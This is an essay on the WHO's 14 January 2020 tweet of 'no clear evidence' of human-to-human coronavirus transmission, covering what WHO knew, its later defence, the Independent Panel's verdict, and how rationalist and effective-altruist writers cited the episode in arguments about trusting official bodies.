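# The WHO's January 2020 statement of "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission, and its use in arguments about AI risk

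## What the WHO said in January 2020 and what it knew

On 14 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted that "preliminary investigations conducted by the Chinese authorities" had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The Washington Examiner reproduced the post in full. The virus, which causes COVID-19, was already passing from person to person, and two months later it had reached most countries. Critics of the WHO have quoted the tweet ever since, and writers on AI risk cite it as a case of an official body that failed to warn people while there was time to act. Whether it supports that lesson depends on where the sentence came from and what the WHO's staff knew when they posted it.

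### WHO's powers, and why transmission mattered

In an outbreak, WHO works under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding treaty with 196 member states, in force since June 2007 (Galea and Briand, *2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Partners' Briefing*, 2020). States must report outbreaks that could threaten others. They have 24 to 48 hours to respond when WHO asks for information (Associated Press, *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info*, 2020). WHO may also collect reports from non-governmental sources, ask the government to verify them and pass them on to other states. Its director-general may declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), which in 2020 was WHO's highest formal alert, even if the affected state objects (Think Global Health, *World Health Organization and Pandemic Politics*). But WHO cannot investigate inside a country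 without that country's consent, and it cannot punish a state that sends too little information. WHO asked China for details on 1 January, and two days later it had a count of 44 cases and no deaths.

How the virus spread mattered most because the response depended on it. Closing the market would more or less end the outbreak if people were catching the virus only from animals there, but it would come too late if they were catching it from each other, because any traveller could then start a new outbreak somewhere else. Between these cases is what epidemiologists call limited transmission, in which each patient infects fewer than one other person on average and chains of infection die out. If the average is above one, transmission is sustained. SARS, a coronavirus disease that emerged in China in 2002 and killed nearly 800 people, spread between people well enough to cross borders. MERS,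 a related disease that people catch mainly from camels, mostly does not. There were therefore two questions, whether the virus passed between people at all and whether it did so well enough to keep spreading, and WHO's statements shifted from one to the other.

### From Wuhan's bulletins to the tweet

The WHO had no investigators of its own in Wuhan before 20 January. It based its notices on information from China's National Health Commission and bulletins from Wuhan's health commission. Its 12 January notice lists four of these bulletins, dated from 31 December to 11 January.

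In its first notice, on 5 January, WHO (2020) reported "no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission" and no infected health workers, and credited both findings to the Chinese investigation team. On 9 January, WHO (2020) relayed from the Chinese authorities that the virus "does not transmit readily between people". Both statements allowed for some transmission. According to Miyazaki and Chih's *Timeline of What Chinese Authorities Were Announcing and When*, the Wuhan commission announced on 11 January that it had found no clear evidence of transmission between people.

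WHO repeated the phrase the next day. In the opening summary of its second notice, *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), it wrote in its own voice that there was "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". Further down, it attributed a narrower finding to the Chinese government, that there was no clear evidence that the virus "passes easily from person to person". A virus can pass between people without passing easily, so the narrower finding does not support the broader claim. On 13 January, in *Thailand responding to the novel coronavirus* (2020), WHO went further and wrote of "no suggestion" of such transmission. Its tweet on 14 January attributed the finding to the Chinese authorities again, but kept the broader wording.

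Xiao Qiang, a research scientist at Berkeley who was following China's official statements, was shocked by how closely WHO's director-general echoed them. *How China Deceived the WHO* presents the tweet as the most notorious example, and its wording supports Xiao's observation.

By mid-January, the Chinese statements included a caveat that the tweet lacks. In a Q&A dated 14 January, which *Wuhan Health Commission Q&A On Outbreak Investigation* (2020) reproduces in machine translation, the Wuhan commission repeated that it had no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. But it added that limited transmission "cannot be ruled out" and that the risk of continued transmission was low. It also described a married couple who had both fallen ill. The husband, who worked at the seafood market, got sick first, and his wife denied having been exposed to the market.

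Nobody can fairly accuse WHO of dropping the caveat from the Wuhan text, because its staff may not have seen that text when they posted the tweet. The text went online at 00:10 on 15 January in Beijing, which was 17:10 on 14 January in Geneva. Published accounts of the tweet don't give the hour, so WHO may well have posted it first. *Human transmission of virus possible* (2020) reports that Hong Kong's under secretary for health, Chui Tak-yi, relayed the caveat on 15 January as the mainland authorities' own conclusion, after two days of talks in Wuhan. But WHO didn't need to learn it from Wuhan, because one of its own experts told reporters much the same thing on the day of the tweet.

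### The briefing of 14 January

The expert was Maria Van Kerkhove, an American epidemiologist who then ran WHO's emerging diseases unit and later became WHO's technical lead for COVID-19. "It is certainly possible that there is limited human-to-human transmission," she told journalists in Geneva, according to the UN Geneva office's record (UNOG, 2020). She added that it might be happening within families and that WHO was preparing for a wider outbreak, according to the Reuters report *WHO says new China coronavirus could spread, warns hospitals worldwide* (Nebehay, 2020).

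The briefing and the tweet differed in emphasis but did not contradict each other, though people often describe them as opposites. Human-to-human transmission could be possible even if investigators had no clear evidence of it, so both statements could be true. At the briefing, Van Kerkhove also went further than the tweet in reassuring people, saying it was "very clear right now" that there was no sustained transmission. Still, the briefing would have given a hospital manager a reason to prepare that the tweet alone would not.

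Some listeners did take the briefing as news. By 13:35 London time, officials at Public Health England were passing round an early Reuters report that there "has been" limited transmission, which was stronger than anything in the UN's record. Nebehay's later version has "may have been". The next morning England's deputy chief medical officer, Van Tam (2020), told colleagues in *Media reports of possible person to person spread* that "we do have P2P [person-to-person spread] by the sound of it". He compared it to the H5N1 bird flu of 2004, whose chains of infection stopped after a step or two, and wondered what more Britain should do, suggesting "perhaps very little other than worrying a little bit more".

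That early headline helps to explain the tweet. In April 2020 Julian Borger of the *Guardian* reported that a middle-ranking WHO official, worried that the briefing conflicted with the initial Chinese findings, had told the social media team to balance it with a tweet. Borger saw no sign of a deliberate strategy to appease China. Business Insider's *An infamous WHO tweet saying there was 'no clear evidence'* (2020) relayed this account and cited its own anonymous WHO source, who said that some outlets had treated Van Kerkhove's remarks as premature confirmation and that "a well-meaning colleague" wanted a counterweight until WHO knew more. The source had reason to prefer an innocent explanation, but the first Reuters wording fits it well. Even if that explanation is right, someone at WHO balanced the judgement of its own specialist with the Chinese government's findings, when WHO's senior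 staff had been complaining to each other for a week that the government was not giving them the data.

### What WHO's staff said to each other

The Associated Press obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings held through January, in which officials complained about how little information they had. "We're going on very minimal information," Van Kerkhove told colleagues in the week of 6 January. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said that Chinese officials were giving WHO news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, WHO's chief of emergencies, complained that two to three weeks into the event WHO had no laboratory diagnosis, no breakdown of patients by age, sex or place, and no epidemic curve. An epidemic curve charts new cases by date and helps show how a disease is spreading, because a single shared source tends to produce one hump of cases,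 while spread between people produces successive waves.

Ryan wanted the WHO to analyse for itself whether the virus spread easily between people. It needed Chinese data to do this, but "when asked for specifics, we could get nothing", Galea said.

WHO publicly said in its 12 January notice that it was "reassured of the quality of the ongoing investigations". The Associated Press infers from the recordings that the praise was mostly tactical. Staff hoped to get more information from Beijing, and they worried about losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. They also sincerely admired how fast those scientists had identified the virus. Ryan warned colleagues that WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania the previous September for withholding details about a suspected Ebola outbreak, and that if it treated China differently and something went wrong, there would be "a lot of finger-pointing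 at WHO". Outside experts told the Associated Press that a more confrontational WHO might have received no information at all.

The recordings are limited evidence. The Associated Press published excerpts but, to protect its sources, would not give WHO the audio or transcripts. WHO then declined to answer questions about the recordings. WHO also received more information from Beijing on 11 and 12 January, after the worst of the complaints, so its staff may have felt better informed by the time they wrote that notice. But the detailed patient data took at least another two weeks to arrive. A health ministry reading the notice could not tell how much of the reassurance was diplomacy.

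### The evidence WHO had on 14 January

WHO knew of 41 confirmed cases in Wuhan, one of them fatal. Chinese authorities had told it that all 41 patients fell ill between 8 December and 2 January, that no new cases had appeared since 3 January, and that none of 763 close contacts had been infected. They had also reported no sick health workers. This was probably the most important of these reports, since hospital staff tend to be among the first to catch a respiratory virus from patients, and WHO's Thai office had singled out illness among health workers as a possible early indicator of person-to-person spread.

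WHO also had reasons to suspect transmission between people. On 8 January, airport officers in Bangkok stopped a woman from Wuhan who had a fever, and Thai scientists later matched her virus to the one in Wuhan. WHO announced the case on the 13th. It did not prove transmission between people, because she could have caught the virus from an animal before she flew, but an infected traveller was unlikely to turn up abroad if a city of millions had only 41 cases. WHO also knew from SARS and MERS that similar viruses can pass between people to some degree. For that reason, its guidance of 10 January had already recommended that health workers take precautions against such transmission, and Van Kerkhove told reporters that it would not be surprising.

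The lack of reported cases offered little reassurance because the Chinese search had low detection power, meaning that it was unlikely to find transmission if there was any. The Associated Press's *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) cites internal bulletins showing that China's national Center for Disease Control registered no cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. Beijing distributed test kits nationwide and eased the criteria for confirming a case only after the Thai case, according to Courthouse News. On 20 January Chinese authorities reported 139 new cases from two days, which WHO's *Update information on the novel coronavirus* (2020) attributed to increased searching and testing.

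WHO's staff could not have known on 14 January that officials had stopped registering cases. WHO also lacked the data to tell whether ten days without a new case meant that closing the market had ended the outbreak or that officials were no longer counting.

### What Chinese officials knew

Three government laboratories had each decoded the virus's full genome by 5 January, but the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish without permission. That day, Zhang Yongzhen's centre in Shanghai privately warned the commission that the virus resembled SARS and "should be contagious through respiratory passages". On 6 January the Chinese CDC raised its emergency level and kept the decision secret even from many of its own staff. State television had already broadcast the punishment of eight doctors in Wuhan for "rumor-mongering". The genome sequence became public only when Zhang's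 team released it on 11 January.

On 14 January itself, the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo described in The Standard's *China memo pointed to virus spreading between people*, Ma called the epidemic "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003" and said it was likely to become a major public health event. The Macau Daily Times reported that when the commission published a notice about the teleconference in February, it left out passages that showed how alarmed officials had been. President Xi Jinping first warned the public on 20 January. The Associated Press estimated that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days between the teleconference and that warning.

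These officials' alarm is well documented, but whether they had proof of transmission is not. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. One Chinese CDC employee said that some researchers there honestly believed the virus spread poorly between people, as MERS does, partly because Wuhan was reporting no new infections. If so, the missing reports misled scientists in Beijing before they misled the WHO. The Chinese government denies any cover-up.

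### What researchers published afterwards

Within about two weeks of the tweet, scientists had published much of what WHO had lacked. In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City, China*, published on 17 January, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London estimated the number of cases in Wuhan from the three infected travellers other countries had found by then. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people, and an infected person had roughly ten days to travel before a doctor would detect the illness. The chance that any given case would turn up abroad was therefore about 3,300 × 10 / 19,000,000, or 1 in 575. Three travellers implied around 1,700 cases in Wuhan by 12 January, with a plausible range from 427 to 4,471. One seafood market could hardly have infected so many people. WHO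 could have done the same calculation on the day of the tweet with the Thai patient alone. It gives nearly 600 cases, though a single case is a weak basis for any estimate.

A week later, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) described the original 41 patients in *Clinical features of patients infected with 2019 novel coronavirus in Wuhan, China*. Twenty-seven had a link to the market and 14, about a third, had none. The Wuhan commission had described the patients without a link as "a few". The wife of the first patient to die also had no known exposure to the market, and she developed pneumonia five days after her husband fell ill. *Initial Cluster of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Infections in Wuhan, China* later concluded that the first cluster was consistent with substantial transmission between people.

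*A familial cluster of pneumonia associated with the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), also published on 24 January, described a family from Shenzhen. Five members had caught the virus on a visit to Wuhan, without going near its markets, and a sixth who had stayed at home caught it after they returned. The sixth infection is hard to explain unless a relative passed on the virus. On 29 January the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2020), a study of the first 425 confirmed patients in Wuhan. It concluded that the virus had been spreading between close contacts since the middle of December. Seven of the patients were health workers who had fallen ill between 1 and 11 January, when WHO was passing on reports that no health workers had been infected.

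It would be unfair to hold WHO to findings that nobody had yet made, but not all of this was new. The 41 patients Huang and colleagues described were the same 41 in WHO's notice, and which of them had been to the market was the kind of detail WHO's staff had been asking for since the first week of January.

### The reversal

On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, the physician leading an expert team that had returned from Wuhan, announced that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's spokesman confirmed this in Geneva the next day, according to UNOG's record. WHO's mission to Wuhan reported evidence of human-to-human transmission on 22 January, but the emergency committee that met that day and the next could not agree on whether to recommend declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them in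 18 countries outside China, according to its timeline (WHO 2020).

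## The WHO's defence and whether it holds

By March 2020 critics were using the tweet of 14 January against WHO. Givas (2020), in *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission*, told Fox News readers that Chinese officials had claimed there was no transmission between people, a much stronger claim than "no clear evidence". In April President Donald Trump, who had accused WHO of warning too late of human-to-human transmission, suspended US funding, as Medical Xpress reported in *'World should have listened to WHO' on virus* (2020). He began to withdraw the United States from WHO that July. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, and Trump ordered it again in January 2025.

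WHO's leaders answered their critics at press briefings in April 2020, and WHO published a timeline of its actions. They argued that the tweet accurately relayed what Chinese investigators had found, that WHO had already told hospitals to guard against transmission, that its officials had publicly warned of it, and that WHO had no power to go to Wuhan and investigate. These claims are all true or nearly so, but some do not answer the criticism.

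### What WHO said in its defence

On 29 April the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that WHO posts country reports "as is". The audio is missing for more than two minutes just before these words in Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Press Conference Transcript April 29* (2020), but he almost certainly meant the tweet, because he next said that WHO held its briefing "earlier the same day". If he had the order right, the tweet came after the briefing, which fits the story that someone at WHO wanted the tweet to balance the briefing.

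The tweet relayed the Chinese finding accurately. But in its notice two days earlier, WHO had called the evidence linking the outbreak to one seafood market "highly suggestive" and vouched for the quality of the Chinese investigations, while its own staff could not get the data they wanted. Anyone who read both the notice and the tweet could reasonably have thought that WHO had checked the findings.

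WHO's hospital guidance, *Infection prevention and control during health care* (2020), is a stronger part of its defence. WHO adapted it from its MERS guidance and put it online on 10 January, according to its first timeline. Hospitals were to put suspected patients in single, well-ventilated rooms, or at least keep their beds a metre apart. Hospital staff were to wear a medical mask, eye protection, a gown and gloves. These are contact and droplet precautions, meant to stop a virus that spreads by touch or in the droplets people cough out. For procedures that release finer particles into the air, such as putting a tube down a patient's windpipe, staff were to wear a closer-fitting respirator. Relatives and visitors had to take precautions too, and hospitals had to record everyone who entered the room. WHO would not have given these instructions if it had been confident that people caught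 the virus only from animals.

The guidance applied only inside health-care settings, though, and only to patients already suspected of having the virus. WHO's travel advice, issued the same day, gave travellers and border officials little idea of what WHO was telling hospitals to prepare for. It said that preliminary investigation suggested "no significant human-to-human transmission", although it also called the potential for transmission unclear and told travellers to avoid close contact with sick people (WHO, 2020). It advised against travel restrictions and said that entry screening "offers little benefit". Two days earlier, airport screening in Bangkok had caught the first case outside China, but one case doesn't prove WHO wrong about screening, which misses infected people who have no symptoms.

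Van Kerkhove gave the fullest version of the defence on 13 April, when Michael Smerconish, a CNN contributor, asked about Trump's criticism. In Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Briefing Transcript April 13* (2020), she says she thought of human-to-human transmission as soon as WHO heard of the cluster on 31 December, because it looked like a respiratory infection. The guidance followed from that suspicion, and she told reporters about it on 14 January. Ryan added that WHO had alerted all its member states on 5 January and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up its incident management system two days later. This is a good defence of WHO's specialists but a poor one of the tweet, because it means that WHO's own expert had suspected transmission for two weeks and that whoever wrote the tweet left her view out.

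Some of WHO's later accounts also make it look better than the record does. Tedros said on 29 April that WHO had called transmission "likely" at the briefing, but Van Kerkhove had called limited transmission "certainly possible". The timeline of 27 April lists the briefing but not the tweet. WHO (2020) replaced that timeline on 29 June and, as last updated in January 2021, includes both the briefing and the tweet.

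The fuller timeline supports WHO's defence. Under the same date, it quotes a WHO risk assessment that called for more investigation, including into "asymptomatic or mildly symptomatic cases that are undetected". WHO therefore did acknowledge that the Chinese search might be missing people, though not in the tweet. The timeline also records that on 19 January, a day before Zhong Nanshan's announcement on Chinese television, WHO's Western Pacific office tweeted that there was evidence of limited human-to-human transmission.

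WHO's remaining defence is that it lacked the power to inspect. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which later reviewed WHO's conduct, agreed, and its *Second report on progress* (2021) called WHO's power to validate reports of outbreaks "gravely limited". WHO asked China for formal verification on 3 January. On the 15th they agreed that WHO could visit Wuhan, and it arrived there on the 20th.

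This explains why WHO knew so little, but it doesn't explain the wording of the tweet. WHO could have added, without sending inspectors, that it had not been able to check the finding itself. Its staff worried that they would lose access if they were candid, and they may have been right. But Beijing agreed to the visit one day after Van Kerkhove told the world's press that transmission was possible. The two events may have been unrelated, but a mild public warning evidently did not prevent the visit.

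### What the negative finding was worth

Even if the WHO only relayed the finding and the Chinese investigators were honest, "no clear evidence" of transmission should have reassured a health ministry only as far as the investigators' search was likely to detect transmission if it was occurring. An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Its numbers are assumptions, since nobody measured them.

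Say that the ministry starts out 80% confident that a new human coronavirus spreads between people, as SARS and MERS both do to some degree. If the virus does not spread, investigators will report "no clear evidence" 95% of the time. (In the other 5%, something misleads them, such as a husband and wife who caught the virus from the same animal.) If it does spread, they will still report "no clear evidence" whenever they miss it. Call the chance of a miss *m*, which is one minus the detection power. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the virus spreads, given the report, is

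0.8 × *m* / (0.8 × *m* + 0.2 × 0.95).

If the investigators miss transmission half the time, this comes to 0.40 / 0.59, or about 68%. If they miss it one time in ten, it comes to 0.08 / 0.27, or about 30%. A careful search should therefore reassure the ministry much more than a poor one, but it still leaves a substantial chance that the virus is contagious.

Whether that is enough to justify a precaution depends on the precaution's cost, *C*, and the loss it would avert if the danger is real, *L*. If the probability of danger is *p*, the precaution saves *pL* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C/L*. For a precaution that costs a twentieth of what it might save, the threshold is 5%, far below both 68% and 30%. To get below 5%, the ministry would have to believe that the investigators would miss transmission no more than about one time in eighty, which is a lot to expect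 of a two-week-old investigation.

The case for cheap precautions did not depend on distrusting China. Even a minister who thought the Chinese investigators were honest and highly competent should have checked the stock of masks and told hospitals to look out for patients from Wuhan.

Trust in the Chinese investigation matters more for expensive measures. If closing a border costs half of what it would save, the ministry should close it when the probability of human-to-human transmission is above 50%, so it should act at 68% but not at 30%. WHO's description of the Chinese work could have changed a sensible decision here, because someone who took it to mean that the investigation would probably have detected transmission would have left the border open.

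The obvious objection is to the 80%. It covers any spread between people, and what a ministry fears most is sustained transmission. Halving the starting figure to 40% gives this:

| Chance that investigators miss transmission | Probability after the report, starting from 80% | Probability after the report, starting from 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 68% | 26% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% |

Every figure is still above 5%, but the last is only just above it, so in that case a precaution that cost a tenth of what it might save would no longer be worth taking. Limited transmission is expensive too. *COVID-19*, the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, published in May 2021, states that the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea involved 185 cases and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism and another $1 billion in response.

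*L*, a weaker part of the calculation, is the loss that a particular precaution would avert, which may be a small part of the damage a pandemic does. A measure that barely works has a small *L* however terrible the disease, so the rule doesn't justify taking every precaution at once.

### The Independent Panel's verdict

WHO's member states asked for the review in May 2020. Tedros chose the panel's two chairs, former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and Zhong Nanshan was a member. A panel formed this way had little reason to be harsh on WHO or Beijing, so its criticisms probably deserve more weight than its praise.

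Reviewing WHO's conduct in January, the Panel called it "rapid and assiduous" in spreading the first alert. It accepted that WHO had warned of possible human-to-human transmission before it was confirmed, and had recommended measures to protect health workers. In describing the risk, WHO had followed its established practice of advising on the balance of existing evidence. The Panel's criticism was that WHO "could also have told countries" to assume, as a precaution, that transmission was occurring. The Panel saw a case for assuming sustained transmission of a new respiratory pathogen of this type "unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise".

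This is the precautionary presumption, which means acting as if the danger is real until evidence shows that it is not. Given the same facts, it can lead to different advice than the balance of evidence, which roughly means asking whether transmission is more likely than not. On the balance of evidence, a ministry left with a probability of 30%, as in the example above, would be told no. Under the presumption it would prepare anyway, as it would under the rule that compares *p* with *C/L*.

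WHO could have done what the Panel suggested without new powers or better data, since it had already made the same assumption in its guidance for hospitals. It did not recommend that assumption to governments as a whole.

The Panel criticised the rules more bluntly than it criticised WHO. It called the IHR "a conservative instrument" that constrains rapid action, and pointed out that they put more emphasis on what states should not do than on what they should. WHO's travel advice of 10 January seems to reflect that emphasis. After SARS, states had tightened the rules so that WHO's director-general had to meet new conditions before acting on an emergency. The Panel also thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, eight days before Tedros declared one. Overall, it concluded that the precautionary principle should have guided the interpretation of the early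 evidence but did not.

Others have retold the verdict more harshly. Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, write that health authorities waited for sufficient evidence of transmission before issuing their warning, whereas the Panel credited WHO with warning of the possibility throughout. The Panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, describes a more mixed message, with WHO warning of possible transmission while also reporting a lack of definitive evidence for it, until 19 January.

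Kriebel and colleagues better explain why the habit is hard to break. Scientists can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and health researchers usually guard harder against the false alarm. This makes sense in clinical medicine, where a doctor should not give a treatment without evidence that it helps. In an outbreak, waiting for evidence can easily be more dangerous than acting without it. Kriebel and colleagues also report the standard complaints about the precautionary principle, that it doesn't settle how much precaution to take, or when, and that precautions carry their own risks. Comparing *p* with *C/L* partly answers these complaints, as long as *C* includes the harm the precaution does. But the comparison requires estimates of *p*, *C* and *L*, and nobody had good ones in January 2020.

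WHO could reply that the Panel was judging with hindsight, and the Panel admits that it was. But the presumption was not new in 2021. Kriebel and colleagues recount that a judge-led commission in Ontario, where SARS killed 44 people, had already concluded that governments must not wait for scientific certainty before taking reasonable steps to reduce risk. That lesson came from a closely related virus and was available to WHO in January 2020.

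### What governments did

Some governments took precautions without waiting for WHO. By 1 January, four days before WHO's first public notice, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen incoming travellers, according to the Panel's companion report. Thailand was screening at Bangkok's airport by 8 January. The Panel later studied 28 countries closely and listed Thailand, Viet Nam, China, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea among those that had contained the virus aggressively. It found that early responders had acted to gain time while they learned more. It also found that SARS had a lasting effect on the Asian countries it hit hardest, whose governments had built clear chains of command for the next outbreak. Their experience of SARS probably explains more of their speed than what WHO did or didn't write in January.

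Health agencies in other countries were using similar reassuring language before the tweet. New Zealand's national health advisory of 10 January, *Update on the cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan* (2020), said there were no reports of "significant human-to-human transmission". *Pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan city, China*, from Ireland's disease surveillance centre (HPSC), relayed the Chinese authorities' statement that no such transmission "could be documented". But the Panel later cited New Zealand as an example of successful containment, so the early reassurance did not determine how the country went on to respond.

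Believing in human-to-human transmission did not automatically lead to action. England's deputy chief medical officer believed in it by 15 January but still thought Britain perhaps needed to do very little.

The best evidence that the tweet made only a modest difference is how governments responded when Tedros declared the PHEIC on 30 January. There was already evidence of transmission in four countries outside China, and WHO's emergency committee advised that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found and isolated cases early. Most governments did little, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It concluded that they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. If a formal emergency did not prompt them to act, a tweet expressing more concern sixteen days earlier probably would not have prompted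 many of them either.

This doesn't clear WHO completely. *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction*, a paper on how experts reasoned early in the pandemic, argues that WHO's delays in declaring the PHEIC and in using the word "pandemic" probably contributed somewhat to the weak global response. That argument isn't about the tweet, but an official who had read several reassuring notices in January might well have taken the PHEIC less seriously, though there is no good way to separate that effect from ordinary reluctance to spend money on a distant threat.

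Many countries then repeated the mistake that had made the Wuhan figures look reassuring. At first they tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so they found few other cases. According to the Panel, a strikingly large number of countries took concerted action only in March, after WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic. The IHR do not define that word or give it legal force. By the time WHO used it on 11 March, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, and hospitals in some of them were filling up.

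## The argument against deferring to official bodies

Deferring to an authority means adopting its judgement over one's own because of who it is. Since 2020, writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, have used the WHO's early record on the coronavirus to argue that people should defer less. Many of these writers, often called rationalists, also write about AI risk.

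People who cite the statement as a reason not to defer to official bodies make three different arguments. Some hold that WHO and similar bodies are unreliable in general, so people should listen to forecasters, betting markets or their own reasoning. Others say that WHO follows a bad rule of treating unproven claims as false. And some critics, mostly outside AI risk forums, blame WHO for repeating the claims of a government with something to hide. These arguments lead to different advice. Someone who accepts only the third would distrust WHO about Wuhan but might trust it about an outbreak in Denmark, while someone who accepts the first would trust it about neither.

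Rationalist writers mostly argue from the general conduct of WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and less often from the tweet of 14 January.

### Forecasters, markets and one's own judgement

In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew one of the broadest lessons. He wrote that he had gained faith in his ability to find individuals with good judgement, expert or not, and to worry when they worried. He regretted doing too little of this in January and February. A reply on another blog, *Experts shmexperts* (2020), granted that the experts' models had noisy data and dubious assumptions, and that many countries had bungled their response, especially those that had not learned from SARS. That last point counts against Aaronson's lesson. If some countries' health agencies did well because they had been through SARS, people need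 to know which agencies to trust, and a general distrust of officials doesn't help them decide.

Another common argument starts from 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic. Informed amateurs had expected a disaster since at least the beginning of March, so, the argument goes, they must have seen something that the experts missed. Max Daniel objected on the EA Forum that WHO had declared a PHEIC on 30 January, almost six weeks before it used the word "pandemic". He had originally defended the timing of the word too, guessing that it had legal consequences and so was never meant as a forecast, but he conceded the point when commenters corrected him. The correction helped his case, because if the word had no legal force, its date was a poor basis for judging WHO. None of this excuses what WHO wrote in mid-January, when the amateurs Daniel was answering had not yet raised any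 alarm.

Yarrow's *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* examines how early the critics were by comparing LessWrong's oldest posts about the virus with what newspapers and governments were publishing at the time. The earliest was a cautious post by a self-described prepper, who recommended vitamins. The next is dated 5 February, and posters became really worried only in the second half of the month. The *New York Times* had already reported on 2 February that many leading experts thought a pandemic likely. The best-known LessWrong post telling readers to prepare went up on 28 February. That was three days after the CDC warned Americans that disruption to everyday life "may be severe", 29 days after WHO declared the PHEIC, and more than six weeks after Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited transmission was possible.

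The EA Forum may have been quicker than official bodies, but the post *Concerning the Recent Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak* probably came after WHO's own mission had reported human-to-human transmission. The post warned readers about severe symptoms and gave the share of patients who needed intensive care, and the first published study of patients did not appear until 24 January.

An obvious weakness of Yarrow's method is that people can worry without posting. Dominic Cummings, then one of the most powerful people in the British government, has credited rationalist writers with convincing him that Britain's policy had to change. Yarrow doubts his account and points out that 229 scientists were publicly demanding tougher measures by 14 March. Another commenter observed that Cummings happened to read rationalist blogs, so his story shows that they had access to him but doesn't show whether they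 were first. Gregory Lewis, a biorisk researcher with a medical background whom Yarrow quotes at length, thought in April 2020 that many effective altruists had been well ahead of most non-experts in seeing the danger. But he complained that they kept rediscovering problems covered in most epidemiology textbooks, such as how to estimate a death rate while many patients are still ill, and that some reached correct conclusions for bad reasons.

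The forecasters and markets that were supposed to replace WHO did badly too. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger much read by rationalists, collected the evidence in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). On 20 February, a group of "superforecasters", chosen by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for their accuracy, gave only a 3% chance that there would be 200,000 cases a month later, and the actual number was higher. The US stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Someone who had stopped listening to WHO after the PHEIC and consulted these sources instead would probably have become less worried. Alexander gave himself a B-minus for his own response. He had begun half-hearted preparations in mid-February and advised his readers to prepare in early March.

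### The dispute over the CDC

LessWrong's sharpest argument about trusting officials, in March 2020, was about the CDC. *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2* listed statements and actions that it described as misleading or signs of a deeper problem. The strongest example resembles what had happened in Wuhan. As late as 29 February, the CDC was reporting no community spread, meaning no infections without a link to travel or a known case. But for most of that month it had tested almost nobody without such a link, and by 1 March it had run 472 tests. The CDC therefore had very little ability to detect community spread, and a reader of its reports could easily have missed this.

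Other items were more debatable. The authors objected that the CDC had called the risk from packages very low and had discouraged healthy people from wearing masks. They suspected that it wanted to save masks for hospitals, and that it had put encouraging the right behaviour ahead of telling the literal truth. They concluded only that readers should discount the CDC's reassurances, because the errors they had found mostly understated the danger. They did not dispute its positive advice, such as washing hands.

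This is a more useful rule than general distrust, though the list can't show how large the discount should be. The authors looked for errors and asked readers to send in more, but without a count of the times the CDC was right, the list can't be used to work out how often it is wrong. One of the authors later reviewed eight of their claims and judged that the five about things that had already happened had held up. The other three concerned the CDC's guesses. The reviewer judged that the CDC had been right about packages, that the authors had been right about masks, and that the claim about people released from quarantine was too vague to settle. The reviewer also wished that they had written down firm predictions.

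David Manheim was among the commenters who objected at the time. Critics of the post said it blamed the CDC for other agencies' restrictions on private testing, although the post's heading had named those agencies. They also invoked the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that when many people can each publish something risky, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to do so, even if nearly everyone else would have held back. Some worried that people who lost faith in the CDC would later refuse a vaccine. When a defender asked whether the general public read LessWrong at all, someone replied that its posts occasionally go viral.

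One participant saw why it is hard to decide whether to trust a blogger over an agency by checking how similar disputes turned out: people must first agree on which disputes are similar. The CDC post is both a blog post criticising an institution, a kind of post that even the CDC post's opponents generally welcomed, and an attack on the only agency able to respond to an epidemic just as the epidemic takes off. People who disagree about the agency are likely to disagree about which comparison is fair, so they end up having the same argument again.

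### Treating "not shown" as "not so"

The argument about the WHO's default rule does not depend on whether the critics were early or the forecasters were right. *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2021) excerpts a 2021 essay in which Alexander complained that science communicators say "no evidence" both when a claim is plausible and probably true but nobody has checked it, and when researchers have solid evidence that it is false. He suggested that writers say "no evidence either way" in the first case.

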